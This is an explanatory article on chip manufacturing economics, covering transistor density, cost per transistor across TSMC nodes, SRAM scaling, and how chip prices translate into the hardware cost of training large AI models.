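# Transistor density, cost per transistor and the cost of AI training: why the trends diverge and which to use

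## How transistors, chip prices and training costs are connected

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries millions or billions of transistors, microscopic switches for electric current. From the 1960s to the early 2000s, transistors became smaller, cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient with each generation of chips, so forecasters could use one of these trends to stand for the others. Now the number of transistors per square millimetre, the cost per transistor, computing speed per dollar and the cost of training a large AI model change at different rates. A forecast or a law based on one of them can go wrong if its author meant to track another.

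The quantities are still connected, mostly by simple arithmetic, as one can see by following a chip from its manufacture to its use in training a model.

### From wafer to trained model

Chipmaking begins with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A factory uses light to print the transistors for many chips side by side on the wafer, then cuts the chips apart. Most AI chip designers own no factory. They buy processed wafers from a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC, which charges per wafer.

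A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, with a name like "5 nm" or "N2". The number in the name once referred to a length on the chip but no longer measures anything physical. Traditionally, a new node shrank the smallest printable feature by 30%, according to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018). A transistor then took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip, about doubled.

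Not every chip on a wafer works. A speck of dust can ruin one, and the yield is the share that survives. The buyer pays for the dead chips too, so cost per transistor means the cost of the processed silicon divided by the number of *working* transistors on it. Flamm, an economist, and Holt (2016), in *Moore's Law*, then head of manufacturing at Intel, split it in the same way:

cost per transistor = cost per mm² of working silicon × mm² per transistor

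The last term is the inverse of density. If a new node doubles the density but also doubles the cost of processing each wafer, the cost per transistor stays the same. Density alone therefore doesn't determine the cost per transistor. According to Flamm, several chip designers complained from about 2012 that their transistors had more or less stopped getting cheaper.

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Its maker mounts it in a package beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, a 2022 AI chip, lists 80 GB of memory that delivers 3.35 terabytes per second. The processor can perform nearly 10^15 operations per second, or about 300 in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If the software does fewer operations than that per byte, the processor spends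 part of its time waiting for data.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip's speed in FLOP/s depends on the number format, or how many bits represent each number. The H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Both figures assume a mode that skips some multiplications by zero, and both halve without it, which leaves about 990 trillion at 16 bits. At 64 bits, a format common in scientific computing, NVIDIA's product page lists 34 trillion. US export rules partly correct for these differences by using Total Processing Performance (TPP), the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. The H100's TPP is roughly 15,800 using either the halved 16-bit speed or the halved 8-bit speed.

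A developer then buys or rents thousands of these chips and runs them together for weeks. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until they fit a body of data. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. For language models, a common rule of thumb estimates it as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word. A model with 170 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 10^25 FLOP.

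The chips never do this at their peak speed, because they spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) cites 48% for BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Among the runs in the paper's data with a known length, the median took about 33 days.

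### What Moore counted in 1965

People usually call the progress of chips "Moore's law", and the name causes a good deal of confusion. Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, started from cost rather than speed or density. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he asked how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a circuit should have to minimize the cost per component.

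In a simple circuit, an extra component is nearly free because it shares a piece of silicon and a package the maker has to pay for anyway. The cost per component therefore falls almost in proportion as components are added. Past a certain point, yield drops and the cost per component rises again, so there is a number of components at which it is lowest. In 1965 Moore put that number at about 50 per circuit. He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component at a tenth of its 1965 cost, and 65,000 by 1975, because the number had been doubling roughly every year. The evidence for this trend was thin, since Moore drew the line through five points, for circuits from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

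This is a statement about economics, and it concerns components per circuit, not per square millimetre, so the number can also rise because circuits get bigger. Ten years later, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by cause in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. The number of components per circuit had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, finer lines for about 32, and cleverer design for the remaining factor of about 100, mostly by wasting less of the surface. Moore thought little room was left for such design improvements and cut the forecast to a doubling every two years.

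Moore's law began as a claim about the cheapest size of circuit and came to cover density, cost and speed, partly because for decades shrinking transistors improved all three together. "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously," Moore (1995) wrote in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, listing speed, power consumption, reliability and cost. He remarked that people by then used the term for almost anything in the industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The forecast had also become a planning device. Flamm recounts that equipment makers, chip makers and their customers timed their work by a shared roadmap of future nodes, so the "law" came to cover the timetable as well.

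Moore himself seems to have kept reading his law as a claim about cost. Holt quotes him in 2015 as saying the message had been about "less-expensive electronics". On that reading, a node that packs transistors more tightly without making them cheaper does not continue Moore's law, though many people would say it does.

### Why smaller transistors did not run hotter

Smaller transistors can also be faster without overheating. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, by Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974), explains how. If a transistor's dimensions and the voltages applied to it are all divided by the same factor κ, and the concentration of impurities in the silicon is multiplied by κ, the current falls by a factor of κ. The capacitance, which is the charge needed to change the voltage by a given amount, falls by the same factor, and the transistor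 switches κ times as fast. Its power is voltage times current, so it falls by a factor of κ². Its area also falls by a factor of κ², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. This rule is called Dennard scaling.

κ was typically 1.4 for a single node, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). The same area of silicon then holds twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, and the chip gives off no more heat. The energy per switching event falls by a factor of κ³, or nearly three. The IBM group tested the idea with κ = 5 and found that the electrical behaviour of the small transistors closely matched that of the large ones once voltage and current were rescaled.

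Leakage current did not scale down with the transistor, as Dennard and colleagues pointed out at the time. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage (the voltage at which the transistor turns on) falls, by about tenfold for every 100 millivolts according to the National Research Council. Thresholds started at around 800 millivolts, so for a long time the leakage was too small to matter. By the 90 nm node it had begun to use a noticeable share of the whole chip's power budget, and designers almost stopped lowering the voltage.

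If the voltage no longer falls, shrinking a transistor by a factor of κ divides the energy of each switch by only κ, instead of κ³. With κ = 1.4, twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast would then give off twice the heat from the same area. Chip makers gave up the speed increase, and clock rates levelled off around 2004. Dennard scaling was over by the mid-2000s, though energy per operation has kept falling by other means.

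Chip designers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, all working in parallel. The arithmetic of AI is largely multiplying big tables of numbers, which is very easy to split among processors, unlike much ordinary software.

### Two identities

How fast an AI chip is for its price thus depends on how many transistors the money buys and on how much work the designers get out of each one:

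performance per dollar = transistors per dollar × operations per second per transistor

Performance per dollar here is peak computing speed divided by price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses TPP instead of FLOP/s and the purchase price of the chip module without its server. Both measures are reasonable, but their results are not interchangeable, so a performance-per-dollar figure should always come with its number format and type of price.

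If a chip costs $30,000 (Epoch AI's price for an H100 in 2023), has 80 billion transistors and peaks at 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, a dollar buys 2.7 million transistors, and each contributes 12,500 FLOP/s. Multiplying the two gives 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. If a redesign doubled the FLOP/s per transistor, performance per dollar would double without transistors becoming any cheaper.

"Transistors per dollar" is based on the price the buyer pays, which covers much more than silicon. Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs about $5,300 to manufacture, less than a fifth of its $30,000 price. A change in Nvidia's profit margin can therefore change performance per dollar without any change at the foundry.

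The other identity leads from the chip to the training run:

hardware cost of a run = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × lifetime in seconds) × chip price

The term in brackets is the total computing that one chip does before its owner retires it. At 40% utilisation for four years, or 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, the $30,000 chip delivers 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10^8 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 200 chip lifetimes, or $6 million worth of chips.

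Training the model on 200 chips would take four years. To finish in 33 days, the developer needs about 8,800 chips, which cost more than $260 million to buy and have most of their working life left after the run. The $6 million is the chips' part of the amortised training cost, which consists of energy and the share of the hardware's cost that the run uses up. The gap between amortised cost and purchase price is also large in practice. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Cottier and colleagues estimated an amortised cost of $40 million and a hardware purchase price of $800 million. The amortised cost is the better guide to what a model costs, but whether a developer can afford to train one depends more on the purchase price.

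The four-year lifetime is an assumption, and the estimated cost depends on it. Cottier and colleagues instead assume that a chip loses value as better ones come onto the market, which is roughly equivalent to a three-year lifetime. A developer who rents chips doesn't need to assume a lifetime and can multiply the price per chip-hour by the number of chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues found that this method gave totals about twice as high, on average, as the amortised ones, though they think public rental prices overstate what the big developers pay.

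The $6 million also excludes servers, networking, buildings and electricity, and is based on chips that are never idle. Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip price by 1.64 to include the server, and by a further 1.23 to include the network between servers. The $30,000 chip then costs about $60,000 installed, so a dollar buys half as much computing, about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Electricity averaged 9% of the amortised hardware and energy costs in their data. Even their estimates exclude buildings and maintenance staff, so $6 million is a lower bound on the cost of such a run.

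Seven quantities come out of this chain, each with its own unit and its own use.

| Quantity | Unit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | transistors per mm² | How tightly can a factory pack transistors? |
| Cost per transistor | dollars per working transistor | Does a new node make transistors cheaper? |
| Energy per operation | joules per FLOP | How much computing can a given power supply support? |
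| Total Processing Performance | trillions of operations per second × bits | How fast is a chip, allowing for number format? |
| Performance per dollar | FLOP/s per dollar | How much speed does a chip buyer get for the money? |
| Training compute | FLOP | How much arithmetic went into a model? |
| Amortised training cost | dollars | How much hardware and energy did the run use up? |

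## Transistor density

A chip's transistor density is its number of transistors divided by its area. A node has no single density, because chips combine several kinds of circuit that differ in density and shrink at different rates. Logic circuits do the calculating, static random-access memory (SRAM) stores data close to them, and analog circuits handle jobs such as sending signals on and off the chip. The density quoted for a node is usually that of its most tightly packed logic, which is only part of any real chip.

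### Peak density and the density of a whole chip

Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that sit in rows. Their area depends on two lengths, the height of the cell and the gate pitch, which is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. Mark Bohr of Intel promoted a formula that turns these lengths into a peak logic density, and Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* applies it to real chips. A small cell with 4 transistors counts for 60% and a large one with 32 transistors for 40%. On TSMC's N5 node the small cell is 3 gate pitches wide and the large one 19, so

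peak density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) ÷ (gate pitch × cell height) ≈ 1.47 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

Angstronomics measured a gate pitch of 51 nm and a cell height of 210 nm in electron microscope images of an Apple phone chip made on N5, which gives 137.6 million transistors per mm². N5 also offers faster, larger cells with a pitch of 57 nm and a height of 280 nm, for which the formula gives 92 million. Nvidia's H100, from the same generation, has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², an average of 98 million per mm². An estimate of its transistor count based on N5's peak density would be 40% too high.

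TSMC also publishes a "chip density" for an imaginary chip of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) explains. The difference can be large. For N3E, the second version of its 3 nm node, TSMC claimed 1.6 times the logic density of N5, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Five 3nm Process Technologies, Adds FinFlex For Design Flexibility*, but a chip density only 1.3 times as high, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update*. A weighted average reproduces the lower figure if SRAM and analog don't shrink at all:

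0.5 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.3

Even the average of 1.3 is slightly too high for a company moving an old design, because it applies to a chip that has this mix after the move. A chip that has this mix on N5, before the move, would shrink to 0.5/1.6 + 0.5 ≈ 0.81 of its old area, a density gain of 1.23 times.

### How node names came apart from dimensions

While lengths still shrank by 30% per node, the number in each node's name was about 0.7 times the previous one. Chip makers kept reducing the number at roughly this rate (28, 20, 16, 10, 7, 5, 3, 2) after lengths had stopped shrinking at that rate. The gate pitch was 90 nm at "16 nm", 66 nm at "10 nm" and 57 nm at "7 nm", according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* (2019). At "5 nm", the gate pitch was 51 nm, and even the tightest wire pitch was 28 nm.

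Gates need room for electrical contacts, and very thin wires have too much resistance, so engineers increasingly save area by rearranging the layout instead of shrinking gates and wires. From N7 to N5, the product of gate pitch and cell height fell from 57 × 240 to 51 × 210 nm², which raised density by a factor of 1.28. Separating neighbouring cells with one dummy gate instead of two raised it by a further factor of 1.19, though this change is not reflected in any length on the chip. The total gain was a factor of 1.52.

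Calculating transistor density from process node names gives wrong results. If the names were literal measurements, moving from 5 nm to 2 nm would raise density by a factor of (5/2)² ≈ 6. TSMC claims that chip density rises by a factor of 1.3 from N5 to N3E and 1.15 from N3E to N2, for a total of about 1.5.

### What each node has gained

Most published gains are foundries' own claims, and N5 shows why they are worth checking. In 2019, TSMC announced that N5 had about 1.84 times the logic density of N7. A year later, Apple released one of the first N5 chips, the A14 Bionic, with 11.8 billion transistors on 88 mm², or 134 million per mm². SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* (2020) put the gain over N7 at only 1.49 times.

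SemiAnalysis attributed the gap to SRAM, which was shrinking more slowly than logic. SRAM can't fully explain it, because the logic cells that Angstronomics later measured had become only 1.52 times as dense. According to Angstronomics, the gap arises because TSMC doesn't use Bohr's formula. TSMC instead compares layouts of a complete processor core, the Arm Cortex-A72, which designers can make smaller by accepting lower speed, so the ratio depends on which two layouts TSMC picks. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, say that TSMC lied, but the choice of layouts seems enough to explain the gap. The measured number was still clearly better for predicting real chips.

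| Step (volume production of the new node) | Logic density, TSMC's claim | Chip density, TSMC's claim | Figures from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm → 16 nm (2015) | about 2× | – | – |
| N16 → N7 (2018) | 3–3.3× | – | – |
| N7 → N5 (2020) | 1.8× | 1.5–1.7× | measured: 1.52× for logic (Angstronomics), 1.49× for a phone chip (SemiAnalysis) |
| N5 → N3E (2023) | 1.6× | 1.3× | estimated: 1.56× for logic (Patel and Ahmad) |
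| N3E → N2 (2025) | 1.2× | 1.15× | – |
| N2P → A16 (planned for 2027) | – | 1.07–1.10× | – |
| N2 → A14 (planned for 2028) | 1.23× | 1.2× | – |

The gain from N16 to N7 covers two steps, because most customers skipped the short-lived N10 in between. Claims in AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology* imply that N10 roughly doubled the density of N16 and that N7 added a factor of about 1.6. No TSMC step since then has doubled density, even by the company's own account. TSMC still described N2 as a "full node benefit", with a chip density just over 1.15 times that of the 3 nm node.

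The 1.2 for N2's logic in the table is for N2P, a slightly improved version with the same design rules. Absolute figures for N2 are much less certain. Jones (2025) complained in *IEDM 2025* that TSMC's conference paper on the node included neither pitches nor the size of an SRAM cell. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports an estimate by the analysis firm TechInsights of a peak of 313 million transistors per mm². TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) relays a figure of 236 million. Applying Bohr's formula to the cell dimensions in the TrendForce report gives almost exactly 236 million. TechInsights, where Jones works on such estimates, instead scaled up its measurements of N3E by TSMC's claimed improvement. A trend line that takes one node from one source and the next node from the other could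 therefore show a rise or fall that didn't happen.

N5 entered volume production in the second quarter of 2020 and N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025. Over those five and a half years, density grew by a factor of 1.5 for a typical chip, or 7 or 8% a year. Logic density alone grew faster, at about 13% a year if TSMC's claims are accurate. If density had doubled every two years, it would have grown nearly sevenfold.

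Density doesn't look likely to grow much faster at the next nodes. A16 keeps N2's transistors but moves the power supply wires to the back of the wafer, which frees room on the front for signal wires. *Clash of the Foundries* (Patel and Koch, 2024) estimates that A16's density gain is about half of what this change could deliver in theory, probably because TSMC wanted N2 designs to carry over easily. Since 2025, TSMC has consistently claimed a logic density gain of slightly over 20% for A14. A13, due in 2029, is a shrunken A14 that saves another 6% of area.

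### The stalled SRAM cell

An SRAM cell stores one bit, usually in six transistors. TSMC's smallest cell took up 0.027 µm² at N7 and 0.021 µm² at N5. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022: Did We Just Witness The Death Of SRAM?* (2022) reported that the first version of the 3 nm node, N3B, shrank the cell by only 5%, and that N3E returned it to N5's 0.021 µm². Patel and Ahmad attribute N3E's larger cell to N3B's poor yields.

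SRAM stopped shrinking before logic because designers had already used most of the ways to shrink it. Part of the recent gain in logic density came from reducing the number of fins in a transistor, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, from two or three to one. Dense SRAM cells have had single fins since Intel's 22 nm node, according to Patel and Koch. The contacts can't shrink much either, since small contacts have high resistance and contacts too close together can short.

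WikiChip Fuse calculated how a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM, and no analog circuits would shrink from node to node. At N16 the chip measures 255 mm², and SRAM takes up 18% of that. At N5 it measures 56 mm², including 12.6 mm² of SRAM. At 3 nm the logic shrinks further and the chip measures 44 mm², but the SRAM still takes up 12.6 mm², now nearly 30% of the total, so designs with more memory gain less from a new node.

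SRAM density rose by 10% at N2, to 38.1 megabits per mm², because TSMC shrank the periphery, the circuits around the cells that read and write them. The cell itself stayed at 0.021 µm², according to a 2025 paper listed in TSMC's *Memory*, although some early coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, gave 0.0175 µm². Multiplying density by cell area, as Jones did for N7, gives the share of the memory block that the cells cover. At N7's 25 megabits per mm², that share was 0.675, or about two thirds. At N2 it is 0.80, so even removing the periphery entirely would raise density by only another quarter. Large caches, where the periphery was already a small share, gain less than 10% from N2.

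TSMC's A14 node should bring the first substantial shrink of the SRAM cell since 2020. TSMC will present a paper on A14 on 12 December 2026, and according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), the cell will be smaller than 0.017 µm². That is almost 20% smaller than at N5, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026). The smaller cell would also explain why A14's claimed gain in chip density (1.2×) is so close to its gain in logic density (1.23×), when the two were far apart at N3E. These figures come from TSMC, and A14 is still two years from production.

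### Adding silicon when density stalls

A designer can also add transistors by using more silicon. A lithography tool exposes at most 26 × 33 mm (858 mm²) at a time, through a patterned plate called a reticle. This "reticle limit" is in practice the maximum size of a single die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer. The H100's die is close to the limit at 814 mm².

Nvidia's next big AI chip after the H100, the B200 of 2024, has two dies near the maximum size, joined so closely that software can treat them as one processor. Nvidia puts its transistor count at 208 billion, 2.6 times the H100's 80 billion. The second die accounts for a factor of 2, and each die has 1.3 times as many transistors as the H100. Both chips come from TSMC's 5 nm generation, so the increase didn't require a new node. With 104 billion transistors on at most 858 mm², each B200 die has a density of at least 121 million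 per mm², against 98 million for the H100. Density thus rose by about a quarter while the transistor count rose 2.6-fold.

The package can grow much further. TSMC (2026) now produces packages of 5.5 times the reticle area, and Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026) reports a packaging yield above 98%. For 2028, TSMC plans packages of 14 times the reticle area, enough for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of HBM. Package area would then be 2.5 times as large after about two years, while A14, also due in 2028, adds 20% to density. A wafer-sized system, at 40 times the reticle area, should follow in 2029.

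Splitting a processor into several dies also lets designers choose a node for each part. Patel and Ahmad expected many companies to move only the computing parts to 3 nm and leave SRAM and analog circuits on older nodes, because those circuits are about as small there. Stacking dies raises the number of transistors per mm² of package without shrinking the transistors. TSMC plans to stack one A14 die on another from 2029. For the longer term, it is working on stacking the two types of transistor that logic needs within a single die. It has shown SRAM cells built this way that are about 30% smaller than comparable conventional ones.

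### What density can and cannot forecast

Density is the right quantity for questions about space. If a design has a known mix of logic, SRAM and analog circuits, the density of each part can be used to calculate the area it needs and check whether the whole design fits on one die. SRAM density also limits how much memory a chip can hold. A die of the maximum size filled only with N2's SRAM would hold 858 mm² × 38.1 megabits per mm², or about 4 gigabytes, which is a twentieth of the H100's HBM. No node on TSMC's roadmap would make SRAM dense enough to replace HBM.

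It says little about price, since wafer prices rise too. Nor does it determine speed: N5's faster cells are a third less dense than its smallest ones. (The "performance density" in US export rules is computing speed per unit of area, a different quantity.)

Energy use can also change independently of density. N2U, a refinement of N2P due in 2028, packs logic only 2–3% more tightly but should use 8–10% less power at the same speed. Conversely, a chip designer reported in the discussion of Chen's *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes* that layouts on N3 were denser than on N5 but used hardly any less power with comparable cells. The wires were closer together, which raised their capacitance per unit of length and roughly cancelled the saving from making them shorter.

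## Cost per transistor

For any given chip, the cost per transistor follows from the cost of a whole wafer:

cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (usable area × density × yield)

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², but rectangular chips can't cover all of a round wafer, and larger chips leave more of the edge unused. A standard approximation gives about 730 phone chips of 88 mm² per wafer, which cover 91% of it, but only about 63 chips the size of an H100, which cover 73%. Yield also falls with chip size, because a speck of dust is more likely to land on a larger chip.

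Estimates from this formula can differ fourfold even when they use the same wafer price. For N5, the website Live in the Future calculates $1.32 per billion transistors, while Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates about $5.40 on a large AI chip. The lower figure comes from dividing the price of a $16,000 wafer by the number of transistors that would fit on its whole area at 171 million per mm², with no yield loss. Angstronomics measured a peak density of 138 million per mm², and the H100 averages 98 million. If the same wafer holds 63 chips with 80 billion transistors each, the cost is $3.17 per billion, and if only 59% of those chips work, it rises to about $5.40. Bajarin keeps the model's inputs private and may have reached the estimate in another way.

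### Whose cost, and in which dollars

A foundry's customers pay a wafer price that covers manufacturing (machines, materials, energy and labour) plus the foundry's margin. TSMC aims for a gross margin of at least 53% (Valerio, 2025, *TSMC Price Hikes End the Era of Cheap Transistors*). At that margin, manufacturing makes up less than half of the average price. When TSMC raises its margin, customers such as Nvidia pay more per transistor even though TSMC's manufacturing cost hasn't changed.

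The customer also has to design the chip and pay for the masks, or reticles, that the factory prints it from. Flamm cites a Gartner study in which designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm in 2004, $170 million at 28 nm in 2010 and $270 million at 16/14 nm in 2014. A $270 million design adds $2.70 per chip when spread over 100 million phone chips, but $900 per chip when spread over 300,000.

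The same new node can therefore lower one company's costs and raise another's. *ChipletPart* (2025), a paper on splitting processors into several dies, uses estimates that logic shrank about tenfold from 45 nm to 10 nm, while wafers became 2.6 times as expensive and chip designs 4.6 times as expensive. By these estimates, the silicon for a given logic circuit costs about a quarter as much, but a company must sell enough chips to recover the extra design cost.

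Nearly all available wafer prices are in nominal dollars, so inflation also affects comparisons over time. US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2012 and 2023, so a transistor whose nominal cost stayed constant became about a quarter cheaper in real terms, or 2–3% a year. Inflation doesn't affect a comparison between two nodes on sale at the same time.

### How fast transistors used to get cheaper

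Flamm estimates that the cost per transistor historically fell by 20–30% a year, a figure calculated mostly from how often new nodes arrived. If each node halves the area of a transistor and a square millimetre of processed silicon costs about the same as before, the cost per transistor halves too. The cost then falls by 21% a year when nodes arrive every three years, as they did until the mid-1990s, and by almost 30% when they arrive every two years, as they did afterwards.

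The cost of silicon per square millimetre stayed about the same because chip makers moved to larger wafers from time to time, and the savings offset the increases in between. The last move, to 300 mm, came around 2002. The industry expected to move to 450 mm wafers at the 22 nm node but never did.

Actual prices only partly agree with the calculation. For foundry customers, the best evidence in Flamm's paper is a quality-adjusted index of wafer prices by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, which fell by 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010. The decline had slowed before anyone sold a 28 nm chip, but the index ends in 2010, just before the disputed years.

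### The dispute over 28 nm

*28 nm* (Or-Bach, March 2014) called that node the last one of Moore's law. Or-Bach argued that chip makers could still shrink transistors but no longer make them cheaper, and that in most cases the same chip would cost more on a newer node. Part of the reason was that features below 28 nm were too fine for the light then in use, so factories had to expose some layers twice, a technique called double patterning. *Paradigm Shift in Semiconductor Industry* (Or-Bach, 2014) illustrated the cost with a chart from the foundry GlobalFoundries.

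Or-Bach had a commercial interest in the claim because he ran MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacking circuits as an alternative to shrinking them. Samsung had the opposite interest because it was trying to sell its 14 nm node, but its director of foundry marketing told a reporter in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising. Buyers' behavior was also consistent with Or-Bach's claim. Flamm notes that Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node and used 28 nm for their graphics chips for five years.

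The claim got new support in December 2023, when Milind Shah of Google gave a course at IEDM, a leading conference on chip technology. According to one slide, each node cut the cost per transistor by 30% until 28 nm, and the cost has stayed level since. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the accompanying chart, in which the cost of 100 million gates (small logic circuits) is flat or rises slightly after 28 nm. Neither this article nor Or-Bach's account of the slide gives the wafer prices, yields or densities behind the chart. Shah may have known real prices, since Google designs its own AI chips, but outsiders can't check the result.

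Intel's data, by contrast, suggest that the cost per transistor kept falling. Holt accepted that the cost per square millimetre of silicon was rising at an increasing rate, but argued that density had risen fast enough to keep the cost per transistor on its historical trend. In the 2015 version of Intel's figures, which Flamm read off a slide for investors, the cost per square millimetre rose by 29% from 22 nm to 14 nm, but the area per transistor roughly halved, so the cost per transistor fell by 38%.

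Flamm found that Intel gave its investors two different histories of cost per transistor. According to a 2012 slide, the cost fell by about 30% a year until 2007 and by 18% a year after that. According to a 2015 slide, it never fell by more than 18% a year at the nodes from 90 nm to 22 nm, and the decline sped up to 19% at 14 nm. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from the density of real chips to a theoretical density, which leaves out the extra space that wiring takes up in a real layout. The area per transistor also shrank by exactly 38% at five nodes in a row, which looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements.

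The 2015 slide also included a forecast of a further 41% cut at 10 nm. When Flamm wrote, Intel expected its first 10 nm products no earlier than late 2018, more than four years after 14 nm. Over that interval, even the full 41% cut would average only about 12% a year.

Despite their flaws, both of Intel's versions show transistors getting cheaper well after Or-Bach's cut-off, or at least through Intel's 22 nm node. This doesn't have to contradict what foundry customers reported, because Intel was describing its manufacturing cost, without a foundry's margin. Intel also made enormous numbers of chips, and Flamm considers the resulting economies of scale a plausible explanation for the difference.

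In a keynote at IEDM 2015, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM criticized the evidence that the cost per transistor had stopped falling. According to *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016), he said that all the charts showing rising costs came from a single report by the consultancy IBS, which had used a model. Foundries publish no price lists to check the model against. Yeric also thought that forecasters gave too much weight to data from a node's early production, before yields had improved. In his own chart, the cost per transistor kept falling for a product with 100 million units, but the curve was much flatter for one with 300,000.

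I expect the objection to weaken the charts considerably as evidence, but it doesn't apply to Samsung's statement, and it was made eight years before Shah's slide.

Some of the disagreement is also about which costs to count. Flamm suggests that the charts that show rising costs include the customer's spending on design and masks, which GlobalFoundries' figures for its own manufacturing exclude.

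Node-by-node tables with recent prices don't settle whether transistors are still getting cheaper, because the result depends on the density figures used. In the table from Live in the Future, which again draws partly on IBS, the cost per billion transistors falls at every node, from $2.77 at 28 nm to $0.97 at 3 nm. From 7 nm to 5 nm, the wafer price in the table rises 1.6-fold, from $10,000 to $16,000, and the claimed density rises 1.88-fold, so transistors get 15% cheaper. With the 1.52-fold density increase that Angstronomics measured, they get 5% more expensive.

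### From N5 to N3E

Patel and Ahmad estimated in 2022 that an N3E wafer cost about 35% more than an N5 wafer and that logic was 56% denser. If yields are equal,

1.35 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 0.865

so a transistor costs about 13.5% less. They round this to 15% and call it the weakest improvement of any major node in more than 50 years.

The result applies to a chip made entirely of the densest logic. With TSMC's typical mix of logic, SRAM and analog circuits, density rises by 30% and the cost per transistor rises by 4% (1.35 ÷ 1.3). If a company moves an existing N5 design with that mix, density rises by 23% and the cost per transistor rises by 10%.

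The 35% comes from industry rumours, which Patel and Ahmad checked against the cost of TSMC's factories in Arizona. The first phase, for N5, was to cost $12–13 billion and process 20,000 wafers a month. TSMC then announced a total of $40 billion for both phases, which left $27–28 billion for the second phase, with a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month at 3 nm. Spending per wafer of monthly capacity rose by 38–55%. This check is rough because the totals include more than the initial construction and equipment.

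Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives different wafer prices, about $15,000 for N5 and about $18,500 for N3, a premium of 23%. At those prices, a transistor on a typical chip would be 5% cheaper on N3E than on N5. The move lowered costs for most customers only if the wafer premium was below 30%, and public estimates fall on both sides of that figure.

### What a 2 nm wafer costs

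For the next step, from N3 to N2, TSMC claims about 15% more density on a typical chip. The most commonly cited price for an N2 wafer is $30,000. Tom's Hardware took this figure from the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, and by February 2025 Jones was describing it as widely circulated. The figure usually cited for N3, $20,000, is older. DIGITIMES reported in November 2022 that 3 nm wafers cost more than that, but Patel and Ahmad denied this a month later.

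In an October 2025 EE Times article, Valerio combined the two prices and concluded that the cost per transistor would rise for the first time at a major node. The arithmetic is right, since 1.5 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.30, a 30% increase.

A week later, a report from Taiwan put N3 wafers at $25,000–27,000 and N2 wafers at about $30,000, an increase of 10–20%. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) compares the two reports, and TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) repeats the second. PhoneArena then applied the 10–20% increase to the earlier N3 price of $20,000 and got $22,000–24,000 for N2, a price no source had reported. The estimate of the change in cost per transistor is still about right, because it depends only on the ratio of the two prices.

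| N3 wafer | N2 wafer | Source of the prices | Change in wafer price | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18,500 | $30,000 | Tom's Hardware | +62% | +41% |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | Valerio | +50% | +30% |
| $20,000 | $24,000 | PhoneArena | +20% | +4% |
| $25,000 | $30,000 | TrendForce, lower N3 price | +20% | +4% |
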